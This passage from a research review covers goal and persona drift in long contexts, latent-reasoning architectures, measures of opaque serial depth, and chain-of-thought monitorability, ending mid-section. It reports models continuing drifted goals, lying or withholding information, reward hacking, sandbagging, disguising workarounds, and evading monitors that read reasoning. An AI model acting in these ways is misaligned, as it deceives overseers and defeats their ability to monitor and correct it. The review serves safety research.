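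Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B in the same simulation and found practically no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o mini run, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

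A model's own history could also mislead it. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning switched on usually followed the new instructions. A model's tendency to obey its original instructions over a user's did not reliably predict its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a direct test of this tendency but drifted in several other experiments.

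These runs are still short compared with real work. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can need to produce millions of tokens to do a task that takes a human expert an hour. The 12-hour runs in *EdgeBench* come closer, but they measured improvement at a task rather than adherence to a goal. Drift may also be harder to notice in longer runs. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, so an overseer who checks them one at a time could miss it.

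### Changed beliefs

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and asked the question again. They also had the models choose between tools, where the choice implied a position, to see whether the models' actions changed along with their answers.

After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases and its actions in 40.6 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated position had shifted in 24.9 per cent and its actions in 40.0 per cent. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones. A tester who only asked a model for its position could therefore conclude too soon that it had stopped changing.

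Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 per cent of political questions after reading long texts, and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. When GPT-5 researched the topics itself, the figure was only 1.7 per cent, so its political answers don't seem to vary much at random when a question is repeated. The safety questions were less stable by design because the researchers had chosen ones on which different models disagreed.

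A changed belief isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that never responded to a good argument would be a poor research assistant. But developers who test a model's moral judgement at the start of a session can't assume that it will give the same answers at the end.

### The Assistant Axis

The experiments so far tracked drift through the models' outputs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and averaged its activations for each character. They also averaged its activations when it behaved normally. Subtracting the average over all characters from the normal average gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis shows how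 close the model is to its usual persona.

The researchers then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Drift did not always cause harm, since a model can take on a harmless persona as well as a harmful one. Still, the further a model was from its usual persona in one turn, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

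To correct the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If h is the activation vector at some layer, v the direction of the axis and τ the minimum, the correction is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

This leaves h unchanged if its position ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ and otherwise moves it up to τ. Applied to several layers at once, the correction cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a few conversations that had drifted without such prompts. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened it, and with the correction it answered more cautiously. None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model, so we don't yet know how well the method works on the systems most people use.

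### Context as a temporary update

The case for using these studies as a preview of learning in deployment rests partly on theory. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, considered a model that sees N examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ, and must predict the output for a new input x. An ordinary way to learn this is to start with a weight matrix W, which predicts Wx, and adjust it to reduce the squared error. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the prediction by

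ΔWx = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢᵀx)

This is a sum of the errors on the examples, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. An attention layer also computes a weighted sum, in which each earlier token's weight depends on its similarity to the current token. The researchers showed that a single simplified attention layer can do this calculation exactly, and that layers trained on such problems learned to do so. The model's predictions improve as if it had trained on the examples, although its parameters never change.

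The layer leaves out softmax, a standard part of attention, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of how models learn from context. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes even this limited explanation, arguing that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent.

A later result is more general. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at an attention layer followed by an ordinary network layer with weights W. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token x without the context C, and A(C, x) its output with the context. Removing the context and adding

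ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to the weights gives the same result. To check this, multiply W + ΔW by A(x). The last two factors of ΔW cancel, which leaves WA(C, x), exactly what the layer would have computed with the context.

This is weaker support for the analogy than it sounds. The formula depends on x, so each token needs a different update, whereas training produces one update that applies to every token. The model also never computes or stores the update. And since the formula holds even for a network with random weights, it can't show that a model learns the same things from a context as from training on it. It shows only that some change to the weights could reproduce the effect of a context on one token.

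### Where the comparison fails

The practical differences are larger. Context is readable, limited in length and gone when the session ends, and it doesn't change the weights that evaluators tested. None of this holds by default when a model trains on its experience.

Drift within a context can also reverse by itself. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on its position the turn before. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker who deals in inside information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it returned to its usual persona and then refused a request for help with a fake passport about half the time. A few ordinary questions would probably not reverse the effects of training.

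Training can also affect behaviour in unrelated situations, as the experiments on insecure code showed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models and found that a learned behaviour sometimes stayed within its training context and sometimes spread to others. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even good behaviour can spread to contexts where it is inappropriate. The training method matters too. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) also reports less drift from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning. Studies of long-context drift involve no equivalent choice of training method.

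### What context studies can predict

Context studies are most useful for finding experiences to examine more closely. If emotional conversations pull a model away from its usual persona, a developer who plans to train on user conversations should examine the emotional ones first. If a model continues the bad habits in another agent's log, the developer has reason to keep such logs out of the training data until someone has tested a copy of the model trained on them.

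Finding no misalignment in a context study is weaker evidence about training than finding some. Insecure code, for example, caused misalignment as training data but not when Afonin and colleagues put it in models' contexts. A developer who screened the data this way would have approved it. Context studies also can't show how large the effect of training will be, how long it will last, or how thousands of small updates will add up.

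The methods of long-context drift studies carry over to learning after deployment better than their numerical results do. Researchers can ask a model the same probe questions, or run it through the same trading simulation, before and after a weight update.

### The same experience in context and in weights

The direct way to test the analogy is to give a model the same experience once as context and once as training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) did this with facts. One of its datasets describes fictional celebrities, such as the director of an invented film. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to supply a celebrity's name from the description, when the data had only given that name before the description. With the dataset in its context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same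 data, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training.

The gap was smaller for a more realistic set of facts about 110 invented categories of animals and objects, where other facts could help the model reach the right answer. Context had almost no advantage on the hardest questions. The difference also depends on a model's earlier training. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that models trained on artificial data applied general rules to information in their weights but relied on similar examples when using their context. Pre-trained language models also used rules in context.

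For facts, then, a context study can overestimate how widely a model will apply what it learns in training, but for insecure code it would underestimate this, so no simple correction would fix both errors. Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a model draw inferences from the data in its context and adding them to the training set. Fine-tuning then often generalized as well as in-context learning, or better. An agent that reflects on its experience and trains on its conclusions may therefore be easier to predict from context studies than one that trains on raw transcripts.

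A similar experiment for goals or personas could start with 50 sets of transcripts, some from ordinary work and some from emotional conversations or agents that had drifted. For each set E, researchers would choose neutral material N of the same length and measure some behaviour, such as the rate of harmful answers, in four conditions:

Δ_context = f(θ₀, ∅, E + q) − f(θ₀, ∅, N + q)

Δ_weights = f(θ_E, ∅, q) − f(θ_N, ∅, q)

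Here q is a test question, and θ_E and θ_N are the weights after training on E and on N. If the sets with the largest Δ_context also had the largest Δ_weights, developers could screen training data by putting it in context, which takes less compute than training on it. The researchers should use some questions close to the subject of the transcripts and others far from it, because the two effects might match only on the close ones.

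The researchers would need to choose the amount of training carefully, since enough repetition could make almost any effect look large. They could stop when the trained copy has learned the main task in the transcripts as well as the original model does with the transcripts in its context, then compare what else has changed. They could also give both versions 20 ordinary coding questions before repeating the test. If the model with the transcripts in its context recovered and the trained copy did not, they would have measured how much longer drift lasts once it is in the weights.

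## What latent reasoning is, and how to measure it

Latent reasoning changes how a system gets from a question to an answer, whereas weight updates and persistent memory change what it keeps from its past. So a model with fixed weights and no persistent memory can use latent reasoning. Several architectures allow it, and they differ greatly in how much of the reasoning an overseer can't see.

### Why an ordinary model has to write

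Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack attention layers and ordinary network layers. Information can move up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. When the model computes layer 10 for a new token, it can use what the first nine layers produced for earlier tokens, but not what layer 10 or any higher layer produced for them, even though it has already computed those results. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such a result "depth-frozen", because only layers above the one that produced it can use it.

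Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model with 30 layers can do one step per layer. After 30 steps, the intermediate result has reached the last layer. The model can continue only by writing the result as a token, which the next forward pass takes in at the first layer. To finish the problem, the model has to write at least three intermediate results.

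Many long calculations can be shortened by doing steps in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Planning seems harder to shorten. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite a result that a standard form of planning has no comparable shortcut if some widely believed mathematical conjectures are true. They therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to plan much in one forward pass.

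A token also carries very little information. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presented Huginn, an experimental model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each token it writes therefore conveys at most log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits. The activations behind that token consist of 5,280 numbers, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits per number. The model can't pass most of those bits on to its next forward pass.

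### Vectors in place of written steps

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced COCONUT, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. An ordinary model uses the vector from its last layer to choose a token, then feeds that token back in as the next input. In its latent mode, COCONUT skips the token and feeds back the vector itself. It then switches to a language mode to write the answer.

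Training starts from written solutions. Suppose someone buys four packs of six pens, adds five loose pens and doubles the total. The written solution has three steps: 4 × 6 = 24, 24 + 5 = 29 and 29 × 2 = 58. In the first stage with latent steps, the researchers replace "4 × 6 = 24" with one vector. The model has to predict "24 + 5 = 29" from the question and the vector, so training pushes useful information into the vector. The next stage replaces the second written step, and so on until only vectors are left between the question and the answer.

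The training objective only requires a vector to help the model predict the remaining text, so the vector need not summarise the step it replaced. It might encode 24 in some recoverable form, or something that a person would never have written down.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that the original COCONUT experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on two sets of logic questions, with 50 passes through the training data. The paper applied the same procedure to models with 7 to 8 billion weights. COCONUT is still unproven at scale. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats a meaningful advantage over written reasoning as a possible result of larger training runs. Training is also slow, because the model must compute each vector before starting the next, whereas it can process all the tokens of a written solution in parallel.

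### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. Huginn has two layers that read the input, four in the middle that it repeats, and two that produce the output. If e is the output of the first two layers and sᵢ the state after i loops, the repeated block R computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

starting from random numbers s₀. Each loop receives e again, which helps the process settle on a result that doesn't depend on the random start. With 32 loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although it stores only eight.

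Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on ordinary text, with no examples of latent reasoning. They drew a random number of loops for each training step, about 32 on average, so that users could choose how much computation to use. The first attempt failed because the model's activations became the same for every token in a sequence. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one. A change to the layers and a lower learning rate solved both problems.

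The gains were largest on problems with several steps. Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model that went through the middle block only once. After both models had trained on the same amount of text, Huginn solved 9.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and the comparison model solved 1.8 per cent. By the end of training, Huginn solved 34.8 per cent with 32 loops and none with a single loop. On a test of everyday common sense, its performance levelled off after about eight loops.

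These figures don't show that looping is a better use of computation, because Huginn's twin did far less computation per token. Raschka, who writes a newsletter on language models, describes a fairer comparison from *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, number of weights and cache size. From fitted trends, *SMELT* estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same error. This is a much smaller advantage than the comparison with Huginn's twin might suggest.

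Ouro is a family of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, compared with Huginn's 0.8 trillion. The larger of its two main models has 2.6 billion weights and runs 48 layers four times. Ouro also learns how many loops to use, though Raschka notes that the released software always computes all four loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the Ouro models match ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. It attributes this to better use of knowledge, since looping did not increase how much knowledge the models could store.

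The gains from extra loops are unreliable, according to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026). Extra loops also take more time and memory. Each loop adds another pass through the block for every token, and a standard implementation stores a separate key-value cache for every loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

A looped model still writes tokens and can still produce a chain of thought, as Huginn did in the test that gave its scores on the mathematics problems. Looping a whole network four times makes the unwritten computation between two tokens four times as long, whereas COCONUT can remove the written reasoning steps altogether. The difference matters for current systems because, according to unconfirmed press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

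### Text with a second channel

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer keeps the token and adds a vector. At each step, the model combines the last layer's activations h from the previous step with the embedding e of the token it has just written (the vector that represents the token at the input):

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are matrices learned in training, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. The activations supply the content, and the token controls how much of each component gets through. This adds less than 1 per cent to the compute needed for a forward pass.

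Training directly on this loop would be as slow as training COCONUT, so the researchers approximated it. They first ran the model normally on a whole text, then shifted the resulting activations one position to the right, combined them with the tokens and ran the model again on all positions at once. In most of their larger runs, 75 per cent of training used one pass, 22 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three. Without the small share of three-pass training, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training.

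The resulting models have a billion weights. After training on 400 billion tokens and further tuning to follow instructions, one full-bandwidth model solved 71.8 per cent of the school mathematics problems, compared with 68.4 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text and 70.1 per cent for one trained on a trillion tokens. On a programming test, it scored 47.6 per cent, between the first ordinary model (44.9) and the second (50.0). The full-bandwidth model used 28 per cent more training computation than the first ordinary model, and it processed each prompt twice to achieve these scores.

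Before instruction tuning, latent feedback often shortened the written reasoning, as expected if the model was doing some of its reasoning in the vectors instead. The effect weakened after tuning, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary models, taught the model to write out every step again. Raschka points out that they did not test whether a model made larger in the conventional way would also write less, so the shorter text may partly reflect greater ability.

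### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a poor way to compare these designs, because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth instead. They break a network's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Circuit depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, so operations that can run in parallel count only once.

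Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C)

The circuit's size can grow at most polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without that limit, a huge table listing the output for every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of serial computation between points that a person can read. The definition treats some points in the computation, such as the tokens, as interpretable. For each interpretable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the interpretable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u).

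Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This takes 2 operations.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, which can happen at the same time and counts as 1. Adding the four products in pairs takes 2 more, and ReLU takes 1, for a total of 4.
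- The output again needs 1 for the multiplications and 2 for the sum, but no ReLU, so it takes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more round. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13. In general, depth grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of their width.

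The same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length hardly affects the bound. For the smaller model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so the maximum of 32,768 tokens adds only 120.

These are upper bounds on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, since a shallower circuit might exist. They also depend on a judgement about what is interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning using only the points marked as interpretable. They also suggest checking whether training taught the model to imitate human text at those points, and how strongly later training optimised for other things.

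### How fast depth grows

In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations per token, and T is the number of tokens. O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The examples assume 50 layers, 4,096 activations per token and 65,536 tokens. They also leave out constant factors, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
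|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 1,400 |
| The same, with all layers looped four times | Four times the above | 5,600 |
| Recurrent blocks | O((L + T) log D) | About 787,000 |
| Latent chain of thought, with T_c unwritten steps | O(L T_c (log T + log D)) | 14 million for 10,000 steps |
| Vector memory that the model can rewrite | No bound from L, T and D | None |

In an ordinary transformer with L layers, a chain of computation must move up a layer each time it moves to a later token, so it runs out of layers after L moves. A recurrent block passes its state to the next token within the same layer, so the chain can continue for as long as the text does. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden vector back into the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again.

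This explains an apparent disagreement about the full-bandwidth transformer. Wang and colleagues say it adds no serial depth during writing compared with an ordinary model. They are right about total depth, since writing T tokens takes T passes through L layers in both. But the longest opaque chain grows from one pass to as many as T, because every pass in an ordinary model ends in a token, which breaks the chain, while the full-bandwidth transformer feeds back a vector that bypasses the token.

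Small engineering choices can have the same effect. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried letting Huginn's loops share a limited key-value cache. If the cache has room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites the first loop's entry. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads what the 17th loop produced for the previous token, so information passes from a later loop back to an earlier one. According to Sheffield and colleagues, opaque depth in this version grows with the number of tokens. An estimate based only on Huginn's 32 loops would be far too low.

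### Memory that the model can rewrite

An agent whose memory stores vectors can read what it stored in the last session, reason further in its activations and store the result, so the opaque chain continues from one session to the next. If an agent with a depth of 4,490 did this once per session, after 1,000 sessions its latest memory could result from a chain of nearly 4.5 million operations that nobody could read. No limit on the size of the model or the length of a session would prevent this. One could calculate an upper bound on the chain's length from the number of times the agent writes to memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it would be too high to offer any assurance.

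Opaque depth can grow without limit only if an agent can both read from and write to its store of vectors. If it could only read a fixed store, each chain would end after one use. Notes in plain text add no opaque depth, because a person can read the result of each session before the next one builds on it.

Memory therefore belongs in any assessment of latent reasoning, even if the model is an ordinary transformer. Sheffield and colleagues consider slow loops through memory less worrying than the tight loop in COCONUT, and they mention a possible variant of their measure that would ignore loops taking a day or a week per step. This variant would suit a developer worried about a hidden plan within one task, but it would miss a plan that an agent developed over several months.

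### NLS depth

Sheffield and colleagues, working at Redwood Research, wanted a measure that companies could calculate before training a model. They argue that some of the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as secretly running copies of itself, probably require planning through a long series of steps that depend on earlier ones. An AI with little opaque depth would have to do part of that planning in text.

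Their measure, NLS depth, uses a stricter rule for deciding which steps break an opaque chain. A step has to be "natural-language-rooted", which means meeting three conditions:

- Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- The step may output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special markers.
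- Developers must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

COCONUT's vectors fail the second condition, as do blends of several tokens and invented tokens that correspond to no human language. The third condition rules out systems that only appear to think in English. For example, a developer could train one network to turn a model's activations into English paragraphs and another to turn them back. If the paragraphs preserved every detail, the system would work just like one that passed the activations directly. Sheffield and colleagues also rule out any step through which training sends error corrections backwards, because this would gradually adapt the tokens to suit later layers instead of human readers.

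Nothing that ordinary post-training does to a model's chain of thought changes its NLS depth. The depth stays the same if reinforcement learning makes the text unreadable, if a developer penalises suspicious thoughts until the model stops writing them, or if the developer trains the model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody can tell before training how readable the text will be. They recommend reporting NLS depth together with direct measurements of monitorability.

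For systems that keep learning, a more important exclusion is training between sessions. It doesn't count towards NLS depth, even when it happens during deployment, because the researchers treat it as something the company does to the model. Weight updates within a session do count, so in-place test-time training would raise NLS depth even though it resets the weights after every input. A nightly update would not, although it can carry unreadable information into every later session. A company could therefore truthfully report a low NLS depth for an agent whose weights had changed hundreds of times since its evaluation.

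For an ordinary transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and 1,152 activations per token, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count gives 1,954. This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model, mainly because the newer definition allows more complicated operations to count as one. Figures calculated under the two definitions shouldn't be compared.

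No open model with a written chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. Looping a whole network twice would double it immediately, and 1,000 COCONUT-style latent steps would multiply it by 1,000.

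The measure is less reliable for small differences. About 12,200 of the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. The procedure has no learned weights and couldn't support hidden planning, so Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high score to a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, another open model, whose extra depth comes from a kind of attention that resembles a recurrent network.

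NLS depth is also a poor measure of a system's scale. If thousands of deeply recurrent agents began exchanging vectors instead of text, the longest chain might hardly change, but much more of their combined computation would be hidden. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total computation done by agents that communicate without readable text.

### What models can solve without writing

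A model may make poor use of the depth it has. Huginn has an effective depth of 132 layers, but *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence in the model's internals of a structured chain of reasoning across loops when it did arithmetic without written steps. The paper cautions that its methods could have missed some latent reasoning, and Huginn is a small model with an unusual training history. Still, on school mathematics problems, Huginn did much better when it wrote its steps out, and extra loops did not make up the difference.

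Latent reasoning can be measured directly by testing what a model can solve when it must answer immediately. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimates "no-CoT time horizons" for leading models. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The no-CoT version estimates how much human work a model can replace without leaving any reasoning to read.

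Sheffield and colleagues welcome such measurements but point out that it is hard to know whether they capture a model's full ability. A model that has learned to work through problems in writing may not use its full ability when told to answer at once, so the test would underestimate it. Researchers can fine-tune the model to answer similar problems immediately, but heavy fine-tuning may teach it abilities it didn't have before. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of problems when asked plainly and 50 per cent after such training. Its ability before the training could lie anywhere between the two. A model might also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, and light prompting would be unlikely to reveal this.

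New architectures would make the test harder to define. An ordinary model has one forward pass to produce an immediate answer. A COCONUT-style model could take ten latent steps or 10,000 before its first word, and the result would depend on how many the tester allowed. The tester would have to report ability at several settings, including the highest one the developer planned to use. The test can't be run until the model exists, so a developer still choosing an architecture has to rely on estimates of depth.

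## Chain-of-thought research and its dependence on text

No-CoT time horizons measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Most other chain-of-thought research studies the text a model does write, to find out whether it is a true account of the reasoning and whether an overseer can use it to catch misbehaviour. Latent reasoning threatens work on both questions, but some of the methods and lessons from that work don't depend on text.

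### Faithful, monitorable, legible

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a rash is an allergy or an infection, and adds that the patient thinks it is an allergy. The model's chain of thought lists three signs of allergy in plain English, and it answers "allergy". When the doctor leaves out the patient's opinion, the model answers "infection" four times out of five.

The chain of thought is legible because anyone can follow it, but unfaithful because it leaves out the patient's opinion, which helped produce the answer. How monitorable it is depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who reads it can predict the answer, but can't tell that the opinion swayed the model.

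If the model had instead written "pt→A, defer", the doctor might not have understood it, but a monitor familiar with the model's shorthand could have seen that the model was deferring to the patient. The shorthand would be less legible but more faithful, and more useful for detecting undue influence.

### Hints, edits and predictions

The rash example works like a planted-hint test. Researchers ask a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A", and found that the models then gave biased answers and justified them without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, found that models trained to reason at length also left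 out the hints in most cases.

Hint tests need a correction for chance. Suppose a hint raises the share of "B" answers from 10 to 60 per cent. About a sixth of the "B" answers given with the hint would probably have been "B" anyway, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate in those cases.

Using a simple hint also takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models with more complicated hints. When a model had to work through a hint to use it, the chain of thought almost always showed that the model had used it. A chain of thought can therefore be unfaithful about small influences and still be informative about a long plan.

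Researchers can also alter the text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then had the model answer from the altered version. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning is removed, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. Results from inserted mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model whose answer doesn't change may have detected the error.

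Editing a chain of thought can also show that its text affects what the model does. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied models that sometimes wrote that they were probably in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and less common when they added them. The remarks thus influenced the models' behaviour, which is good for monitoring but bad for the evaluation, because some of the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test.

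The third approach is to predict behaviour from the text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to check another's reasoning for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They found that GPT-4o could monitor reasoning models more capable than itself, and that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

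Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), turned this approach into a set of standard tests. A monitor has to answer one of three kinds of question:

- *Intervention:* did a change the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- *Process:* which steps did the model take, on a problem with only a few possible solutions?
- *Outcome:* does the model's work have some property that researchers can check, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring?

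The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero, because it clears no honest work.

### A fragile source of evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a position paper by around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, calls monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety. It argues that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require the kind of long planning that an ordinary transformer has to do in text. But this argument only covers reasoning that a model can't do without writing. Whether a model also writes out reasoning it could do silently depends on its tendencies, which training can change.

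Chains of thought can also easily become hard to understand. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes used ordinary words, such as "illusions", in a consistent but obscure way, so a reader can see every step and still not know what the model means. This affects research findings as well as monitoring. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that the study's results on deception depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

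### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In Guan and colleagues' tests, Astra's chain of thought was less informative to a monitor than Sol's at most reasoning lengths. The monitor also generally did worse on Astra when it saw both the reasoning and the actions, and did better only when it saw actions and outputs without the reasoning.

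Most of the fall occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer ones. But a gap remained on two tests. In one, which resembles the rash example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the influence was sometimes easier to find in the answer than in the reasoning.

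Wording also made a difference on impossible coding tasks, where Astra often described a workaround as a normal way to organise the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. A higher score doesn't always mean that a model is more honest. In one test that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch from its actions because it hid the leak less skilfully.

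OpenAI also instructed both models to evade detection. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the models' reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions, and was designed to miss as little as possible, caught almost all the sabotage in the main test. Deliberate underperformance was harder to detect, and OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch a model that did this covertly.

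One reassuring result was that Astra did not seem able to hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a secret mathematics task was hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor with full access always noticed it. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), considers this too optimistic, because written reasoning can help with a harmful task without itself being incriminating.

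Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra mathematics problems to solve in a single forward pass. It estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post using different tasks, gives estimates from about 9 to 150 minutes depending on the method. The size of the increase is therefore very uncertain.

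The Institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It also has preliminary evidence that legibility declines in later turns of a long task. If that holds up, short tests will overestimate how well an overseer can follow an agent that works for days.

### Control over the chain of thought

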